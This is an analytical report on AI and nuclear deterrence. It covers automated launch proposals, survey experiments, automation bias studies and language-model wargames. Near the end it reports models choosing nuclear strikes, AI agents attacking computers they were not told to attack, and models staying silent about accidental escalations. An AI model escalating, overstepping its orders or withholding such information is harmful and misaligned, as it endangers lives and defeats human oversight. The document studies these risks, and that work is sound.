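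About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and, if an attack came, remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy they had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

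The manual mode would let a president choose a response calmly in advance. Lowther and McGiffin say presidents take no part in nuclear exercises, so that choice would probably be better than one made in a few minutes during an emergency. But a president with a good briefing could prepare this way without AI.

The automatic mode, like any retaliation machine, adds little deterrence for a country with missile submarines at sea. If an enemy already thinks there is a 95 per cent chance of retaliation, a machine might raise this to 99 per cent. It is hard to imagine a leader who would risk national destruction at 95 per cent but not at 99. According to the ChinaTalk interview, Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

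Software that matches an attack to the nearest scenario will also pick a scenario even when the real event resembles none of them. If a single missile of uncertain origin came in, the software might select the plan for responding to a small Russian attack. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch errors made by only one of them, but not errors they all learned from the same simulations. A rival that saw Washington switch to automatic operation might also think the United States was preparing a first strike.

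### Would people believe a machine?

Until recently nobody had much evidence about whether automation makes a threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this by asking British people to imagine a crisis in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the rest of NATO have promised to defend. Putin announces that Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

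In one version of the story, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch them by itself if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the threat in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the system is on.

Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 800 members of the public in September 2023, to about 1,060 others in February 2024, and to 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public saw either the automated or the human version of the nuclear threat, while the MPs saw both in random order.

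| Measure | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Putin's red line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

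The 12.3 points are a change in people's estimates of a probability, whereas the 9 points are a change in the share of MPs who would defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the rise in public belief at over 13 points in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their essay for a wider audience. The paper gives 12.3 for the first sample, and the 13-point figure in its main text is about accidents, so the essay's figure may come from the second sample.

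The result for MPs is the most interesting but also the most fragile, because nine per cent of 117 is only ten or eleven people. The MPs became more willing to back down without becoming more convinced that Russia would fire. *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the paper, puts their average estimate of that likelihood at 38.5 per cent for the human threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the computer, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive backing down to a machine. The study did not test either explanation.

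Automating the threat also had less effect than explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the MPs first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat under human control raised their opposition to crossing the red line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and giving control to a computer raised it by another 0.18. In the first public sample, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the line after an explicit threat, whether a human or a computer controlled it.

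A real government would find it much harder to convince a rival than these numbers suggest, because the respondents did not have to wonder whether the machine existed. Russia would be very unlikely to show NATO its source code, and it could gain from bluffing. But partial belief might be enough to deter. Suppose British ministers think there is a 10 per cent chance that Putin would fire if the decision were his, and a 20 per cent chance that he has switched on a machine that would certainly fire. The total risk is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent, almost three times the risk without the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a leader caught bluffing to find later claims less useful.

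### A threat that serves an invader

In the Estonia scenario, the country with the machine is the aggressor. An invader can use deterrence to stop others from helping its victim, as the imagined Putin does when he warns off NATO countries that might rescue Estonia. Lowther and McGiffin want to deter an attack on the United States, but the machine makes both threats more convincing for the same reason.

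Whether an automated system only defends its owner or also protects its conquests depends largely on what triggers it. The Soviet Perimeter system responded only to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so it could not help the Soviet Union seize territory. A system that responds to NATO aircraft over Estonia would protect a conquest of Estonia. But other countries cannot inspect the trigger, and the owner could change it overnight.

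Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would be unwilling to give up control in this way. They expect a government to be most tempted when it is losing a conventional war or fears that a first strike would kill its leaders. Some of the drawbacks would also come late. In the first public sample, explicit nuclear threats of either kind increased support for higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, but new weapons take years to build, and a crisis may be over in days.

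NATO could build its own automated launch system to make its threats as believable as its rival's, but a clash that set off one system could then set off the other. Schwartz and Horowitz advise against it. They would rather strengthen the forces that can survive a first strike, threaten sanctions against anyone who builds an automated launch system, and rehearse responses to threats that rely on one. They also favour a treaty banning automated launch, with matching laws in each country, although they admit that nobody could reliably verify compliance. These measures could make automation less attractive to a rival without requiring anyone to trust a computer with nuclear weapons.

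### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could affect deterrence much more if it helped one country find another's weapons. For decades, no great power could expect to succeed in a disarming strike, which destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire, mainly because submarines and mobile launchers were hard to locate. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could change this.

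Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how a lead in AI could make a counterforce strike possible. The leading country would use AI to improve its sonar, other underwater sensors and satellites until it could follow the rival's submarines. It would also weaken the rival's ability to launch on warning by using stealthier weapons, attacking the networks that carry warnings, and making the rival's leaders less sure of what they were seeing. The rival would invent countermeasures, but Pimpale expects the country with better AI to defeat them faster than the rival could replace them. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead would gain this capability in two to five years.

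In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end the deterrence that they credit with preventing total war between the superpowers. AGI here means AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

The attacker would have to locate every one of the rival's submarines at once. Suppose the rival has four at sea and new software gives the attacker a 90 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so there is roughly one chance in three that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Even with a 99 per cent chance of locating each, the risk of missing at least one is about 4 per cent, which few leaders would accept to win a war they could avoid.

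Mobile missiles pose a different difficulty because they can move after an attacker finds them. If an incoming missile takes half an hour to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep watching it and redirect the missile in flight. Roads and terrain narrow the search, and AI could help to predict the route, but clouds, tunnels, decoys and jamming all make the launcher harder to track or hit.

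The evidence for a coming breakthrough is thin. Better software cannot recover a signal that no sensor has picked up, and a sound that fades into the sea's background noise may be lost. AI could also help the hiding side design decoys or plan less predictable patrols. The attacker could never rehearse the whole strike against a real enemy. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of a "great deal of hype" about AI's effect on deterrence, especially from people in the AI industry, and contrasts it with the greater caution of researchers such as Edward Geist. Pimpale's figure of two to five years is therefore best read as a guess about what might follow from a lead that no country is known to have.

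Fear of a disarming strike can do damage even if the strike would fail. Suppose a government considers a war started by mistake ten times as bad as losing its weapons to a real attack. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real, and *s* the chance that waiting would cost the government its weapons. Firing at once does less expected harm than waiting only if

*qs* > 10(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* > 10/(10 + *s*).

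If most of its missiles would survive and *s* is 0.1, the government should be at least 99 per cent sure before it fires. If it believes that AI has exposed its forces and *s* is 0.9, it needs to be only about 92 per cent sure. It would then fire on some warnings that it would previously have waited out. The threshold depends on what the government believes about its rival's AI, and that belief may be badly wrong.

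The Soviet Union had this fear in the early 1980s, and software made it worse. *Out of the Loop Again* describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to the 1983 scare, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

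Attacks on command networks could unsettle deterrence even if submarines stay hidden. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran crisis war games with officials, officers and academics from several countries. Many of the players who had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had such a weapon also launched a nuclear attack. Real leaders would probably be more careful, because they would have to live with the results. But AI that found more weaknesses in command networks would give governments more chances to attack them.

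The same AI could strengthen deterrence if a government used it on its own networks. A program that finds a flaw in nuclear communications is useful to an enemy, but also to the owner, who can repair it. A government that trusts its communications and its submarines has less reason to fire early or to build an automatic retaliation system. This use also frightens rivals less than a better system for finding submarines would, because it does not threaten their weapons.

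### Deterring with less destruction

Another proposal would replace some nuclear threats with precise conventional ones. A short paper from the Royal Australian Air Force suggests AI could make non-nuclear weapons fast and accurate enough to cripple an enemy's ability to wage war. Each side would then deter the other through "mutually assured debilitation" without having to threaten the survival of humankind.

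This has an obvious moral appeal, and it also eases the credibility problem. A leader who would hesitate to kill ten million civilians might not hesitate to destroy an air force on the ground. But a more believable threat can still deter less. If an enemy sees a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack that would lose it 1,000 points, its expected loss is 50 points. If it sees an 80 per cent chance of a conventional attack that would lose it 50 points, its expected loss is 40.

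A greater difficulty is that the proposal is for a disarming strike. If the weapons could destroy a rival's missiles or cut its leaders off from them, the rival would have the same reason to fire early as if it faced a nuclear strike. Conventional weapons might be even more worrying, because a leader could use them first without breaking the long tradition against nuclear use. The proposal looks safer between countries without nuclear weapons, or where the attacker can aim at ships, airfields and ammunition and reliably avoid nuclear forces. Avoiding them could be difficult, because in many countries nuclear and conventional forces share the same radars and communications.

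### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states should use deterrence to restrain the development of AI itself. They worried that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, might dominate all the others or lose control of it. Under their proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

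*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible sabotage. A state might begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupt the model a rival was training, and in extreme cases it might destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. If the threat of sabotage worked, no state would have to carry it out, because governments would restrain their own projects. The threat would then be an alternative to a treaty that nobody can verify for a government that will accept restraint only if its rivals do too.

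The threat of a cyberattack on a data centre is also easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because carrying it out is unlikely to bring down the attacker's own country. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the threat would slow both sides down, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

MAIM's main weakness is that nobody knows exactly what should trigger the sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and AI development has no equivalent. A bid for superintelligence might look like ordinary commercial research until it was almost finished. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A state that misjudged a rival's progress could attack a harmless project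 or miss a dangerous one. So although MAIM would avoid the need to verify an agreement, it would depend on states spying on each other effectively.

Better security could also make the arrangement more dangerous. If AI companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, a state could threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* considers this dangerously unstable. The credibility problem would also return, because a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a nuclear war.

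The precedents for sabotage are not encouraging. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States later used cyberattacks against North Korea's and, together with Israel, against Iran's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and North Korea now has them despite the sabotage. None of these cases shows how China would respond to an American attack on its most valuable laboratories, or how the United States would respond to a Chinese one. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warns that deterrence has to take account of Chinese perceptions, values and attitudes to risk, which may differ from American ones.

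Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. It concedes that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predicts that opinion will change as the danger becomes clearer. This reply is persuasive if a rival really is seeking total power, but much less so if the threatened state has only an ambiguous picture of a large data centre. That may often be the case, because AI projects are hard to observe.

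Even if MAIM worked, it would do little about AI in nuclear command. Software that recommends or automatically launches a strike does not have to be superintelligent. A government could run it on a few computers in a bunker, so rivals would have no giant data centre to watch or sabotage.

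## Whether people remain in control when AI advises them

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who approves a strike recommended by software keeps that promise, but can stop a mistaken strike only if someone notices the mistake. Doing so requires the president or an adviser to have information that did not come through the same software, enough time to compare it with the recommendation, and the confidence to overrule a machine that is usually right. Officers had some of these advantages during past false alarms, when the machines were much simpler.

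### Four false alarms

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false warnings of nuclear attack, each of which probably lasted less than ten minutes. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning headquarters in Colorado and at two other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. But senior officers checked the raw data from the warning satellites and the radars around the country, and neither showed any missiles. People were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly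 Like the Real Thing*.

Forden blames a training tape that someone had mistakenly loaded into the live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this explanation a distortion. Test software simulating an attack had reached the live screens, and the commander of the warning headquarters later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how it happened. The officers on duty had only minutes, while his investigators spent four months running tests to find the cause.

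On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip made the screens show two attacking missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no launch. This alarm probably woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. His military assistant told him that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places them in June 1980, which better fits a 3 a.m. call.

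Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a warning on 26 September 1983, had much less to check it against. Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that strong sunlight bounced off high clouds, and the system, which was about a year old, reported several launches. Satellites, which had helped to end the American alarms, caused this one. Petrov doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles because his superiors had taught him to expect an all-out one. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. Soviet leaders already feared a first strike, and a speech by the head of the KGB, published by the National Security Archive (2018), shows that from 1981 the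 KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for one.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast on a path like an American Trident missile's. They feared that it would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the warning crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connects Russia's president with his military advisers. Forden infers that the briefcase's display showed no massive attack, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that,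 because officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake.

In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people could compare the alarm with a separate source of information. The 1979 and 1980 errors, both American, arose between the sensors and the screens, where AI that merged satellite and radar data would also operate. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that a Pentagon unit plans to develop this kind of technology. Agahi expects that AI could also help operators spot a faulty sensor, which would be useful because technical failures caused several past alarms. But if the merging software went wrong, officers could catch the error only by checking the separate satellite and radar readings.

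These cases cannot show that people will reliably catch the next false alarm. If officers had ever started a nuclear war because of one, there might be nobody left to study it, so every case in the record ends well whatever the true odds were. Four cases would be little evidence even without this problem, because officers with only an even chance of holding back each time would still hold back all four times about once in 16.

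Lesser false alarms were more common. In October 1979, for example, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. Each alarm that officers correctly dismissed is some evidence of good judgement, but officers who grow used to dismissing alarms might one day dismiss a real one.

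Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that "human safeguards" ruled out an irreversible response to a computer error. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

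### How advice can mislead a person

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to act on bad advice or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer might, for example, confirm an attack because the software wrongly reports one. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The example doesn't show that anyone deferred to a machine, or that officers without AI would have checked more carefully.

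People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

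Even a person who trusts the software as much as it deserves may not have time to check its advice. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If the president had only three, an officer who needed five minutes to check with the radar stations could not finish in time. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) worried that faster analysis by AI would only encourage faster decisions. Some delay is useful in itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports an expert's view that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, can help calm a crisis.

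Option framing, the way a list of choices influences which one people pick, can affect even people who don't trust the machine. Suppose software offers a president strikes with 5, 50 or 500 warheads. The strike with 50 may seem moderate because it is in the middle. If the list instead offered waiting for confirmation, 5 warheads or 50, the same strike would be the most extreme choice. A president who doubted everything the software said about the enemy could still choose from its list. Little is known about how strong this effect would be in a nuclear decision, and the 2025 workshop called for more psychological research on it.

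Teaching officers to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it might also make algorithm aversion worse, and it would not give anyone more time or a better list.

### Tests on the public and on cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. It tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

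In most rounds, the participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answer after an AI advised them. People with the least background changed it about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more about it. Skill at the task also mattered. With an AI adviser, people who had got every practice round right changed their answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who had got none right.

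These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer was sensible when the advice was right. A later experiment separated reliance from being misled. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer.

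| Result with an AI adviser | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for skill, background and other differences) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after right advice, share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That row probably exaggerates the problem, because they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to change. The cadets did five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser, which comes to about 519 advised rounds. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, nearly all of them.

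The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice is more convincing, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove that military training caused it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, they knew more about AI than the public did, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Even the cadets accepted about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice, on a task where they could have seen the error for themselves.

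A nuclear warning would be a much harder test. The officers could not compare it with a guide to wing shapes, and they would know that a mistake either way could kill millions of people. That might make them more careful or more willing to let a machine decide. The experiments also did not test whether people would miss an attack because the AI gave no warning.

### A better alarm that people trust too much

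Suppose a real attack comes on 1 day in 10 million, and a warning system always detects it but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. False alarms would be far rarer than they were in the American system, which produced at least four in seven months during 1979 and 1980. Over 10 million days, the system would give one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

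If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to 1 day in a million, an alarm would still have only about a 1 in 11 chance of being real. But officers might trust the system far more, as Scharre feared, because they would probably never see it make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

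| | Old system | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1 day in 100,000 | 1 day in 1 million |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 11 |
| Chance that people act on a false alarm | 1% | 20% |
| Mistaken launches | 1 day in 10 million | 1 day in 5 million |

With these invented levels of trust, the better system doubles the risk of a mistaken launch. The risk is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people act on one, so cutting false alarms tenfold reduces the risk only if people become less than ten times as likely to act on one. If people still acted on just 1 per cent of false alarms, the AI would reduce the risk to 1 day in 100 million.

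How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on politics. In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 each day, an alarm from the old system would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. But unusual troop movements, jamming and test launches might also make false alarms more common. If their rate rose to 1 in 1,000 a day as well, an alarm would be only about 50 per cent likely to be real. A program can estimate how closely a signal resembles a missile, but estimating the chance of an attack also requires judging a foreign government's intentions. A screen that showed "99 per cent confidence" could be badly misleading if it didn't specify whether the figure referred to the signal's resemblance to a missile or the chance of an attack.

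### Remedies

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that promises to keep people in the loop may provide only an "illusion of safety". They want governments to set a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and to calculate whether their systems stay within it. Engineers do a similar calculation for nuclear power stations by multiplying together the probabilities that each safeguard fails.

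Suppose AI generates a false threat once in 100 years, automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of these, officers miss 1 in 100 of the rest, and a leader acts on 1 in 20 of the warnings that get through. The annual risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 20 million, which meets the limit. But if officers trust the automatic checks so much that they miss half of the false threats that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 400,000, which is 25 times the limit. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how people behave, and Saltini and Pan concede that the method does not handle human and organisational failures well. Any remedy meant to strengthen human control has to make people's errors less dependent on the software's.

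The historical evidence is strongest for independent sensors, which helped to end three of the four alarms Forden describes. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently launched satellites to watch the missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings in all of them at once. This evidence comes from a few cases rather than experiments, and it applies only while the sensors' readings stay separate.

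A second person is a weaker safeguard when the two do not decide independently. If two officers each wrongly approve 10 per cent of false alarms and decide independently, both will approve only 1 per cent. But if they look at the same screen and the junior officer follows the senior one, the rate could stay at 10 per cent. The experiments on the public and the cadets did not test pairs. Officers at three command posts conferred during the 1979 alarm, but the raw data settled the matter, so that case is poor evidence that a second opinion alone helps.

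Some experimental evidence supports telling people how reliable an adviser is. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group from the public made almost no distinction, so the information may help only people who know how to use it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A nuclear warning program could not display a well-tested error rate for real attacks.

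Training with false alarms is promising but mostly unproven. The cadets' results suggest that education helps, and the review on consistent accuracy suggests that people stay more alert if they sometimes see the machine fail. Neither study tested nuclear warning drills. Drills can also create the danger they are meant to prevent, as in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live screens. The United States then built a separate facility to keep simulated attacks out of the live computer, but the GAO found in 1985 that false warnings had continued.

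Evidence from both experiments and history indirectly supports giving people more time to decide. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. The historical evidence is stronger. If each of Forden's alarms lasted less than ten minutes, a leader who could safely wait ten minutes would have outlasted all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop pointed out that governments can also gain decision time without AI, in ways that may sometimes be less risky. For example, they could plan to ride out an attack.

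## Whether AI systems escalate crises or exceed their orders

Even an attentive officer will miss some bad advice, so it matters how often an AI system would give it. Researchers have tested this by having large language models lead or advise imaginary countries. The models often chose force, and sometimes nuclear weapons. But their choices changed so much with the rules and wording of the exercise that nobody can yet predict what a model would recommend in a real emergency.

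In 2026, some AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code and the internet) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

### The first wargames with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, and in each simulation one model played all eight nations. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyber attack, and others began with no crisis. The researchers ran each one ten times.

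Every model escalated at first, and none had reduced the tension by the end. In rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, though one model is weak evidence. Stanford HAI (2024), a Stanford University policy brief on the study, cites a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

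Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Both groups recommended rules of engagement, then a response as the crisis developed. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so it provides little evidence about nuclear use. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

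### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two imaginary superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 but far more troops. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

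Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, a single nuclear strike on a military target 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

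Payne reports nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the games and threats of a strategic attack in 76 per cent. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure may be too high. Payne counted every action that scored 450 or more as nuclear use, but two of those actions are only threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a country made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games that ended without a strike, the share would still be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the paper had not been peer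 reviewed.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won six out of eight. Payne thinks the deadline caused the change, but acknowledges that he could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the story. One scenario with a deadline, for example, included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

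The rules also rewarded force. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more forceful action, so a country that made a concession while its rival attacked lost territory immediately. A big enough lead won the game outright. A side could even win by destroying its rival's capital, because the game might end before the rival's submarines fired back. The models' refusal to concede anything is therefore less surprising than it would be in a real crisis.

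### The end of one game

In one game GPT-5.2 faced Gemini in a scenario called Regime Survival. The instructions told each side that the other wanted to overthrow its government, and that when the alternative was national annihilation "all options must be considered". The side with more territory after 20 turns would win. For most of the game GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out. The last three turns went as follows:

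- On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, and did so.
- On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but ordered only a conventional assault.
- On turn 19, it was behind on territory and had almost run out of time. It announced several nuclear strikes on the battlefield and chose them. Gemini had predicted nothing worse than an all-out conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had so often held back.

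GPT-5.2's written reasoning described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". But under the game's accident rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. The strikes escalated by three steps and became an attack on Gemini's capital and population centres, and Gemini lost the game.

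Payne interprets the strike as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for bluffing. That interpretation is doubtful, because GPT-5.2's announcement on turn 19 exactly matched the action it chose. Gemini would have seen the announcement only on the next turn, and the game was over by then.

The accident rule also makes the models hard to compare. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, while Claude never went beyond threatening to destroy cities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, suggests that Claude was luckier. Claude reached that level, two steps below all-out war, ten times. Suppose it chose the threat each time, the chance of an accident was 10 per cent, and an accident was equally likely to add one, two or three steps. Each choice then had about a 7 per cent chance of turning into all-out war, and Claude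 had only about an even chance of avoiding this all ten times. The models' deliberate choices are better evidence, and neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 ever chose all-out war.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the game prompted them to consider doing so. If an AI adviser recommended such silence in a real crisis, it would defeat the purpose of a direct line between governments.

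### How wording changes the answer

In a long game, it is hard to tell what caused a particular choice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used repeated single questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

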